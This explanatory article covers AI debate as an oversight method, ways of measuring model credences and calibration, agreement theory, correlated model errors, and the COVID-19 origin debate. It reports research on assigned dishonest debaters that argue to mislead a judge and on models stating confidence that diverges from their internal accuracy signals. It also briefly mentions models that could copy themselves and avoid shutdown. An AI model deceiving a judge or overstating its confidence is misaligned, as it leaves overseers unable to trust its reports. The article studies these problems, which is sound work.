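# AI agents debating contested scientific questions, and what their convergence shows

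## How AI debates are set up and how credences are measured

An AI debate is an exchange in which two or more language models argue about a question over several rounds. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write an answer piece by piece. It becomes an agent when given a role, a memory of the exchange and sometimes tools such as web search. Researchers first staged these debates to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided, and later to get better answers from the models. Researchers and hobbyists have since used debates to examine disputed factual questions, such as the origin of COVID-19. They ask each agent for a credence, the probability it gives to a claim, and track whether the credences move closer together from round to round, which is called convergence. How much an observer can learn from convergence depends a good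 deal on the debate's rules and how the credences are obtained.

### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the older of the two main formats in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They were addressing a problem with training AI systems on human approval. People can often recognise a good answer, but a very capable system's answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. They proposed rewarding a second system for finding it.

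Irving and his co-authors proposed a zero-sum debate game in which two agents see the same question and each states an answer. The agents take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test in each setting.

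"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge decides on the single line of argument the agents have pursued, without hearing the whole case for either place.

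A mathematical example from the same work shows why that might be enough. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, far more than the judge could count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half again, and after about thirty such steps they are arguing over one number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can, with perfect play on both sides, settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can settle only questions in the class NP, which most theorists believe is much smaller.

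Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that language models were too weak in 2018 to argue in prose, so the first test of debate used images. Two programs had access to a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. One program claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. When six pixels were picked at random, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six, it chose the honest program's digit for 88.9% of the images. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the classifier chose between only two digits in the debate, rather than ten. In a variant that allowed all ten digits and let the dishonest program change its claim during the debate, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

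In the original proposal, the agents choose what to argue for and may choose the same thing. For the picture test, Irving and colleagues fixed one side as honest and the other as a liar, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, it is the best strategy. Later experimenters have mostly kept the fixed sides, so the format now counts as assigned-side debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a typical recent version. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each received one of two statements, one true and one false. They wrote at the same time, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn, and could see only the earlier rounds. The judge picked a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the debate.

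Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning throughout, because developers train such models to be truthful, and two debaters may drift toward a shared position and put the same content in different words. Debaters under such a rule are not free to agree, so their continued disagreement is not evidence about the question, but the judge's credence can still change.

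Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser argue for one answer, which is correct in half of the cases. A fair comparison has to include the cases where the adviser is right and those where it is wrong. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran a small-scale replication of an earlier experiment on reading questions. The judge model answered 39 of 40 questions correctly with a correct adviser, 13 with an incorrect adviser, 33 with two debaters, and 16 with no help.

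### Deliberation among agents

The newer format has no judge and no sides. Du, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) to make a model more accurate. Several copies of the model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning, and is asked to use them as advice and update its own answer. The cycle repeats; most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. Because any agent may revise its answer, "open deliberation" describes the format better than "debate".

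One sample question asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent makes an algebra mistake, tries out some values and answers 225, while the other computes 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the second round, the first agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, and changes its answer to 560. In the third, it adopts 595, saying that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees.

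The final answer is right, but the last message contains no new calculation, and nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether the agent had followed the reasoning or simply deferred.

How quickly agents reach consensus also depends partly on how the experimenter words the prompt. Du and colleagues found that prompts which made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. They found the models rather "agreeable" overall, perhaps because they were trained on human feedback, and some groups settled on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

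### Reading a credence from a model

The simplest way to measure an agent's credence is to ask for it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), each agent gives a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that its answer is accurate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses a similar prompt, but 0 means completely uncertain and 100 means completely certain. The difference matters on a question with two possible answers, because complete uncertainty there is a credence of 50%, not 0. An agent that reports 40 on the likelihood scale ought to switch to the other answer, while one that reports 40 on the certainty scale mildly favors its own. Carro and colleagues also gave their judges a certainty scale, and scores on such scales must be converted before they can be treated as probabilities.

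Agents also tend to state high credences. When Du and colleagues asked their agents directly how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even when copies of the same model contradicted one another.

Another method uses the probabilities from which the model generates its text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

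p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This penalizes long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. The result still measures how probable the words are, and it changes with the text before them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five openly available models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

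A researcher can also have another model rate how sure the agent's text sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) has the rating model judge by tone, without using outside knowledge. Such ratings come close to people's. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's scores for short texts correlated with human scores at 0.884, where 1 would be a perfect match. But tone is a poor guide in an assigned-side debate, since a debater told to defend a false statement will try to sound sure of it. *Belief Engine* (2026) uses the arguments instead. Its software extracts the claims in each message, scores their strength for or against the proposition, and adds the scores up as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against). Each shift can then be traced to an argument, but the resulting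 stance depends as much on the scoring rule as on the model.

These methods can give very different readings of the same answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token probability on the same items, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. One possible cause is that models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a direction in the space of those numbers can carry a particular kind of information. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction that carries information about accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that carries stated confidence. A model may therefore have usable information that its answer is weak and still print a high percentage.

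Training and role also affect how far a model's confidence can be trusted. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) cite evidence that training on human feedback makes confidence less trustworthy even as accuracy improves. They also cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it, which is relevant to debates because agents repeatedly reread their own earlier answers. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one agent build a case about the score an essay deserved and another attack that case, while a separate model rated the quality of the reasoning rather than how sure it sounded. Token probabilities identified badly flawed reasoning fairly well for the agent that built the case (0.804 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect),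 but less well for the critic (0.634).

Two agents could converge in their stated percentages but not in their token probabilities, so a report of convergence is hard to interpret unless it says how credences were measured. Behaviour offers a partial check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, tie confidence to whether a model would give the same answer if asked again. Du and colleagues noticed that it was very hard to argue agents out of facts that all copies of the model agreed on, and suggested "ease of persuasion" as a separate measure of confidence.

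### Calibration and the Brier score

All of these numbers must be compared with the truth. A source of credences is calibrated if 70% of the claims it gives a credence of 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that gives every answer a credence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its credences are useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

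The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes in both virtues. It is the mean squared distance between credence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the credence the agent reports for claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and an agent that answers 0.5 to every claim scores 0.25. An agent gets its best expected score by reporting its actual credence.

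Suppose that an agent gives credences to four claims, and that a debate then makes it surer of all of them:

| Claim | Outcome | Credence before | Squared error | Credence after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| B | true | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| C | false | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| D | false | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
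| Brier score | | | 0.145 | | 0.245 |

The agent is on the right side of three of the four claims both before and after, so its number of correct answers doesn't change. Its Brier score has worsened to about what it would get by answering 0.5 on every claim, almost entirely because of claim C. If a second agent had ended with the same credences, the two would agree almost perfectly and both would be badly overconfident about C.

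Real scores can fall in this region. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.231 for people who judged AI debates and 0.335 for people who heard a single adviser. Developers seldom publish such figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

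### Questions with and without a known answer

Computing a Brier score requires knowing which claims are true, and nobody knows this for the questions people most want AIs to debate. Three kinds of question are easily confused. On open questions, specialists themselves disagree, as they do about whether the virus behind COVID-19 first reached people through the animal trade or through a laboratory. In public disputes, large parts of the public reject something that specialists regard as largely settled. Rahman and colleagues drew on these disputes, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. On test questions, the experimenter knows the answers from the start. Examples include the treasure chest and the statement pairs of Carro and colleagues, which cover topics that few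 people know well or argue about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

Most measured results come from public disputes and test questions, because only there can answers be marked, but the hope is that debate will help with open questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about later experiments, whose answers were clearly right or wrong. Even the work on public disputes measures whether debate moves people toward the specialists' view, and open questions have no such view.

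The 2018 proposal gives reasons to expect difficulty in applying debate results to contested scientific questions. Its rules let an agent win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's points. That suits the count of primes, where one wrong figure makes the total wrong, but Irving and colleagues concede that it fits badly where a strong case consists of many weak pieces of evidence, as a case about the origin of an epidemic usually does. They suggest that debaters state a confidence for each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown, and some scientific questions remain open because the decisive records or samples are missing. A good judge would then have to reward an agent that admits ignorance and argues well that ignorance is justified,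 without letting agents avoid every hard question that way.

Good results on test questions give some reason to try debate on open ones, but no scores yet support the inference that it will work there too. On an open question, the experimenter can record how far the agents' credences moved and whether they converged. Whether convergence is evidence about the question depends on how the agents formed their views.

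## When agreement between reasoners counts as evidence

If two people investigate a question separately and reach the same answer, that answer usually becomes more credible, because each could have noticed something the other missed. How much more credible depends on what evidence each of them had and how likely they were to agree on a wrong answer. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the theory long before debates between language models were possible.

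### Aumann's theorem and its successors

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a prior, meaning they would give every claim the same probability if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Aumann proved that if the probabilities they then give a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

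The proof works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge between Alice and Bob that Alice's credence in a claim is 70%. Their common knowledge leaves open several possibilities for what Alice has privately seen, but her credence must be 70% under each. The probability of the claim given only their common knowledge is the average of her credences across those possibilities, so it is also 70%. The same argument applied to Bob shows that this probability equals his credence, so his credence must be 70% too.

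Aumann's proof gives no procedure for reaching common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis supplied one in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Two people take turns stating their credences, and each uses the other's number to narrow down what the other has observed. If each could have made only finitely many different observations, they always end in agreement. The paper also shows that, for any number of steps, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step and then agree. Each repetition is still informative, because it rules out observations that would have changed the speaker's credence.

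Agreement reached by exchanging probabilities does not always use all the evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one toss of a fair coin, and the claim is that the two tosses match. Each gives the claim a 50% probability whatever they see. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's numbers, although either could settle the matter by naming the side that came up. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the coins landed heads 51% of the time, Alice would say 51% after heads and 49% after tails, so Bob could infer her toss from her number. But this works only with exact numbers, because agents who round to the nearest 5% would both still report 50%.

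*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004) shows that two agents in such a conversation can come within ε of each other with high probability by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Halving the permitted gap from 10 percentage points to 5 therefore multiplies the bound by four. In outline, whenever a reply is still likely to differ from the previous statement by more than ε, the average square of the stated credence rises by at least a fixed amount proportional to ε². That average cannot exceed 1, so the number of such replies is limited. Aaronson extended the result to larger groups, with a bound that grows with the number of agents and the number of steps a message needs to cross the group.

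He also points out that this process is unlike ordinary argument. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks 90%. In an ordinary argument she might hope to move him to 10 or 15%. Under the theorem's conditions, she should expect his next number to be 90% on average, because her best guess of any better-informed estimate is her own current one. Agents who split the difference between their numbers are therefore not following the process the theorem describes. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale, and a later theorem about AI debate uses the same idea.

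None of these results guarantees that the agreed number is close to the truth. Aaronson calls agreement with external reality "irrelevant" to his analysis, and notes that two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree before exchanging any messages. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the agents reasoned well, even though good reasoners with a shared prior will end up agreeing.

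An observer cannot tell from stated credences alone whether two people are reasoning rationally. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that any finite sequence of stated credences could come from two perfectly rational people with a shared prior, unless someone claims complete certainty and the next statement differs. In one of their examples, the two speakers say 25% twice each, and then both say 75%. An experimenter who stopped that exchange after two rounds would have recorded stable agreement on 25%.

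### Pooling clues and averaging credences

A small example shows what agents should do with each other's credences. Alice and Bob start at 50% on some claim. Each then sees a clue that turns up 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, which takes each of them to 70%. If the clues are independent, apart from both depending on whether the claim is true, the odds multiply:

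odds = (50/50) × (70/30) × (70/30) = 49/9, or a probability of 49/58 ≈ 84.5%

Each of the two agents has a reason to believe the claim, and neither has yet counted the other's reason. Taking both reasons into account, the correct credence is higher than either agent's own. Averaging their credences gives 70%, which is too low.

If Alice and Bob both read the same article, they have only one clue, and 70% is correct. If they think it equally likely that they read the same article or two independent ones, they should go to about 75%. Two credences of 70% can therefore justify different conclusions, and Alice and Bob have to say where their credences came from to work out which conclusion is right.

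Convergence is a poor measure of progress in this example. The two credences start equal, so an experimenter who records only the gap between them would see no change, whether the pair stayed at 70% or correctly moved to 84.5%. Agents who agree can also become overconfident. If three agents have all read the same article and each treats the other two as independent sources, they will all rise to about 93% on evidence that supports 70%.

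### The likelihood ratio of agreement

An outside observer often sees only that the agents agree, not the clues they relied on. That observer can treat the agreement itself as a clue and ask how much more often the agents agree on a claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a panel agrees on 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so agreement raises a credence of 50% only to 60%. A failure to agree would be more informative. It happens with 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so it should lower the credence from 50% to 20%.

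Researchers can estimate such ratios on test questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computing course. In each run, a participant asked a model the same question 50 times. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. On this set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Its most common answer was right in 48% of all runs, so high agreement raised the chance of a correct answer only from 48% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

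Agreement was stronger evidence of correctness for some models than for others. In a smaller check with 48 questions and ten samples per question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time overall and 80% of the time when its answers were highly consistent. For Claude Opus 4.7, the larger model, accuracy rose only from 58% to 64%. In Ding's main study, agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but the correlation never reached 0.6.

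Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options rather than the science. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every ordering for only 56% of them, and a smaller version of the model's for 35%. A model that favours options in certain positions, regardless of their content, will agree with itself and perhaps with other models that have the same bias.

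All these ratios come from test questions, so on an open question an observer has to borrow one and hope that it carries over.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of opinions

A panel agrees on false claims mainly because its members tend to make the same mistakes. When n agents each give a numerical estimate and the observer averages them, statistics gives an exact measure of the loss. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Then:

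variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent agents would bring the variance down to σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent agents:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent agents. Fifty such agents count as about 1.6, and a panel of any size with this correlation cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

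Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured such a correlation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, all 20 models together would be worth about 1.5 independent raters. The true correlation may be lower, because judgements of fit are subjective. If a human rater was too harsh on one résumé, every model would appear to make the same error on it.

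Kim and colleagues counted how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly had picked the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These rates cannot be used as ρ in the formula above, but they show that models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An experimenter who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

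Shared errors also affect debates in which a model acts as judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

The rate of shared wrong answers depends on which cases the researcher counts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by every case in which at least one of the two models is wrong. Kim and colleagues divide only by the cases in which both are wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, both miss 10 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those. The rate is 6 out of 10 by Kim and colleagues' measure and 6 out of 30 by the 2026 paper's. The lower figure is more useful for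 a debate because it includes the cases in which one agent is right and could correct the other.

Voting cannot remove errors that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting because weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy, and identifying the best model required an answer key, which an open question lacks.

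Models from different companies share confident errors too, though the evidence is thinner. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. Each model's general preference for certain options would produce about five such matches. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make models that find the right answer appear to share an error.

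### Whether language models can disagree at all

In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg objects to applying Aumann's theorem to language models because they have no beliefs to revise. The models otherwise seem to fit the theorem's conditions better than people do, since copies of one model are identical, which is about as close to a shared prior as possible, and agents in a debate can read everything the others write. But the theorem is about beliefs, meaning probabilities that someone assigns to states of the world and revises in light of evidence. According to Konigsberg, a language model assigns probabilities only to strings of text. It may print that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. On this account, if an agent answers differently in the next round, that is because its prompt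 now contains the other agent's message.

Konigsberg also argues that the agents lack private information. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same information, so their answers differ only because tokens are chosen at random. Two different models disagree because their developers trained them differently, but neither has observed a relevant fact that the other missed. He calls both cases "pseudo-disagreement". When Bayesian reasoners disagree, each can infer that the other has some evidence, but he argues that an observer learns only about the models from pseudo-disagreement, and nothing about the world. He thinks agreement between models is equally weak evidence, because models trained on similar text tend to produce similar answers.

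Something without beliefs can still provide evidence, however. Konigsberg himself mentions a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. A low reading is still good evidence of cold, because it is more probable on a cold day than on a warm one. A model's answer is also evidence if the model gives it more often when it is true, as models do on test questions. Ding's results are hard to reconcile with the view that agreement between samples carries no information about the world, even if it often carries little. Konigsberg accepts that wide divergence between answers can reveal a difficult or ambiguous question. If models are more often wrong on difficult questions, this divergence is also a reason to doubt the majority's answer.

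His point about private information also depends on how the experimenter sets up the debate. An agent that searches the web and finds a study the others haven't seen has evidence of its own, and the others can learn something from a change in its credence. Even copies with the same prompt can help one another, since one may catch another's arithmetic error. Aumann's ideal reasoners gain nothing this way, because they have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know.

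The objection does count against treating percentages from several copies of one model as independent evidence. Taking more samples averages out the random choice of tokens but not the errors that training has built into the model, much as two thermometers on the same sunny wall will agree on a temperature that is too high. In *TRACE*, a proposed format for recording AI reasoning, Chang and Chang (2026) make a similar point about methods in which a model checks its own work: the samples come from closely related distributions, so their agreement may reflect the answer most familiar to the model. They also expect an agent told to argue an opposing role to produce coherent answers that it would otherwise rarely give. If so, assigning sides is a way to find more arguments, and the number of agents on a side is no evidence that the side is right.

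### A human comparison: arguing about AI risk

People do have beliefs and private evidence, but long argument between them can also leave a disagreement almost unchanged. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what divides them. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven thought this very unlikely, including nine "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The other eleven were specialists worried about the risk. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

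The sceptics' median credence went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved, and not all of that movement came from argument. Of the six members of this group who lowered their credence, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. At the end, a typical sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the worried group's credence.

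Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the near future explain little of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

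Much of the disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups also disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

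The two groups seem to have had different priors, in which case Aumann's theorem did not require them to agree. Aaronson doubts that this kind of explanation is fundamental. He argues that different friends or teachers would only have given people different experiences with which to update the same prior. A real difference in priors would have to be there from the start, perhaps in people's genes, and he asks what grounds anyone could then have for favouring their own. The participants did give some weight to other people's opinions. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

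Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either side's prior. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers an earlier and larger project, reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. However, accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

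Scientists who have worked with their opponents on joint studies report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change of belief and 24% described none, while 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. These are the scientists' own accounts, and their projects usually produced new data, unlike the forecasters' discussions.

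A group of 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly cannot show how arguments usually go. But if capable people can understand each other's case and still be far apart after eight weeks, agents that converge within two or three rounds may have started from the same prior, or may give way too easily. Agreement is also more informative when the agents are hard to persuade. Agents that give way easily will agree on false claims nearly as often as on true ones, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is close to 1.

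## The origin of COVID-19, argued by people and by AI panels

People and AI systems have both argued about the origin of COVID-19, which allows a rough comparison between them. In the best-documented human debate, Saar Wilf and Peter Miller each staked $100,000 on the result. Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that analyzes disputed questions by giving each piece of evidence a numerical weight and combining the weights with Bayes' rule. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory, and Wilf had offered to bet on any of its conclusions. Miller, a programmer and physics student with no experience of formal debate, believed the virus had reached people from animals, which researchers call a natural or zoonotic origin.

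### The debate and the rulings

The fullest account is *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander. He held both men's stakes and came to agree with Miller, so he is not neutral, but he made dozens of changes to his account when one or the other complained.

Both men approved the two judges. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate ran over three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each session, each side had an hour and a half to present its case, and then both sides spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the session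 on genes. Unlike most AI debaters, the debaters here had chosen their sides and believed what they argued.

Each judge gave a separate ruling worth half the stake, and both ruled for Miller. He had estimated beforehand that a fair judge would side with him about 80% of the time, which gave him a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of losing both rulings if the judges' errors were unrelated. But both judges watched the same debate, and a speaker who misleads one may well mislead the other. If they always ruled alike, the chance of losing both would have been 20%. The second ruling is therefore weaker support for a natural origin than a ruling from someone who had studied the question separately.

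Alexander's credence in a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. Wilf moved towards a laboratory origin, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had raised its probability of one. On the prediction site Manifold, traders first favoured Wilf's side to win by 70 to 30, then shifted towards Miller as the recordings came out. A separate market on whether the virus came from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%. Many of its traders may never have watched the debate, and others may have thought Miller argued better without thinking he was right.

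### The evidence for each origin

Miller's main evidence came from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. He argued that the first five officially confirmed patients were vendors there and that half of the next 40 had links to it. Positive samples from the market clustered in the corner where most of the wildlife was sold, including raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus.

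He also argued that the virus could not have been circulating for long before these cases. Infections doubled about every 3.5 days, so an outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and been 256 times as large. Nobody has found signs of an outbreak that size.

Wilf answered that doctors found market cases because they were looking for them. He argued that an infected laboratory worker could have started a chain of infections elsewhere in the city, which went unnoticed until someone carried the virus into a crowded, badly ventilated market. Miller replied that the authorities began looking for market links only on December 30, after the earliest cases. Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), supports Miller with records from one Wuhan hospital system, where 10 of the 19 earliest patients had links to the market.

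The case for a laboratory origin starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which ran one of the world's main programmes on bat coronaviruses. In 2018, the institute and American partners applied for money to collect such viruses and add a furin cleavage site to them. This is a short stretch of the spike protein that an enzyme in human airways can cut, which makes a virus more infectious. The virus that causes COVID-19 has such a site, but no other known sarbecovirus (the group that also includes the first SARS virus) does. Compared with BANAL-52, its closest known relative, it has 12 extra genetic letters in a row that complete the site. These include two copies of CGG, a code for the amino acid arginine that is common in animals but unusual in viruses.

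Miller pointed out that the funder had rejected the proposal, and that the proposal left the engineering to the American partners. The institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point, and BANAL-52 became known only after the pandemic began. An engineer would probably also have chosen a standard cleavage site instead of an odd one that virologists expected to work badly. Insertions of this length occur in nature, and a virus that copies some of its host's genetic material by mistake would pick up the animal spelling too. Deigin replied that laboratories often have unpublished samples, and that researchers might have tested an unusual site on purpose. The institute's full records could settle much of this, but outsiders have seen only parts of them.

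Both sides also drew on the virus's early family tree. The first cases fall into two lineages, A and B, that differ by two mutations. Lineage A is closer to the bat viruses and so looks older, yet all the known market patients had lineage B. Deigin concluded that the outbreak began somewhere else and reached the market later. Miller noted that B infected about twice as many people and was more varied, which suggests it began spreading among humans first. He proposed that two animals had separately brought the two lineages to the market, where investigators also found A in one environmental sample. A much-cited paper had put the odds of two separate jumps at 99 to 1, but Alexander reports that the paper's correction of a coding error lowered them to 6 to 1.

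### Six analyses of the same evidence

Wilf, Miller, both judges, Alexander and Daniel Filan, who had followed the debate, each assigned numbers to the evidence and combined them. Alexander reprints a reader's list of the results as base-10 logarithms of the odds of a laboratory origin, so an increase of 1 means the odds are ten times higher. The last column converts the logarithms to odds.

| Analyst | Log₁₀ odds of a laboratory origin | Approximate odds |
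|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 2.7 | 500 to 1 for |
| Alexander | −1.2 | 16 to 1 against |
| Filan | −1.4 | 25 to 1 against |
| van Treuren | −2.5 | 300 to 1 against |
| Stansifer | −3.1 | 1,300 to 1 against |
| Miller | −20.7 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 against |

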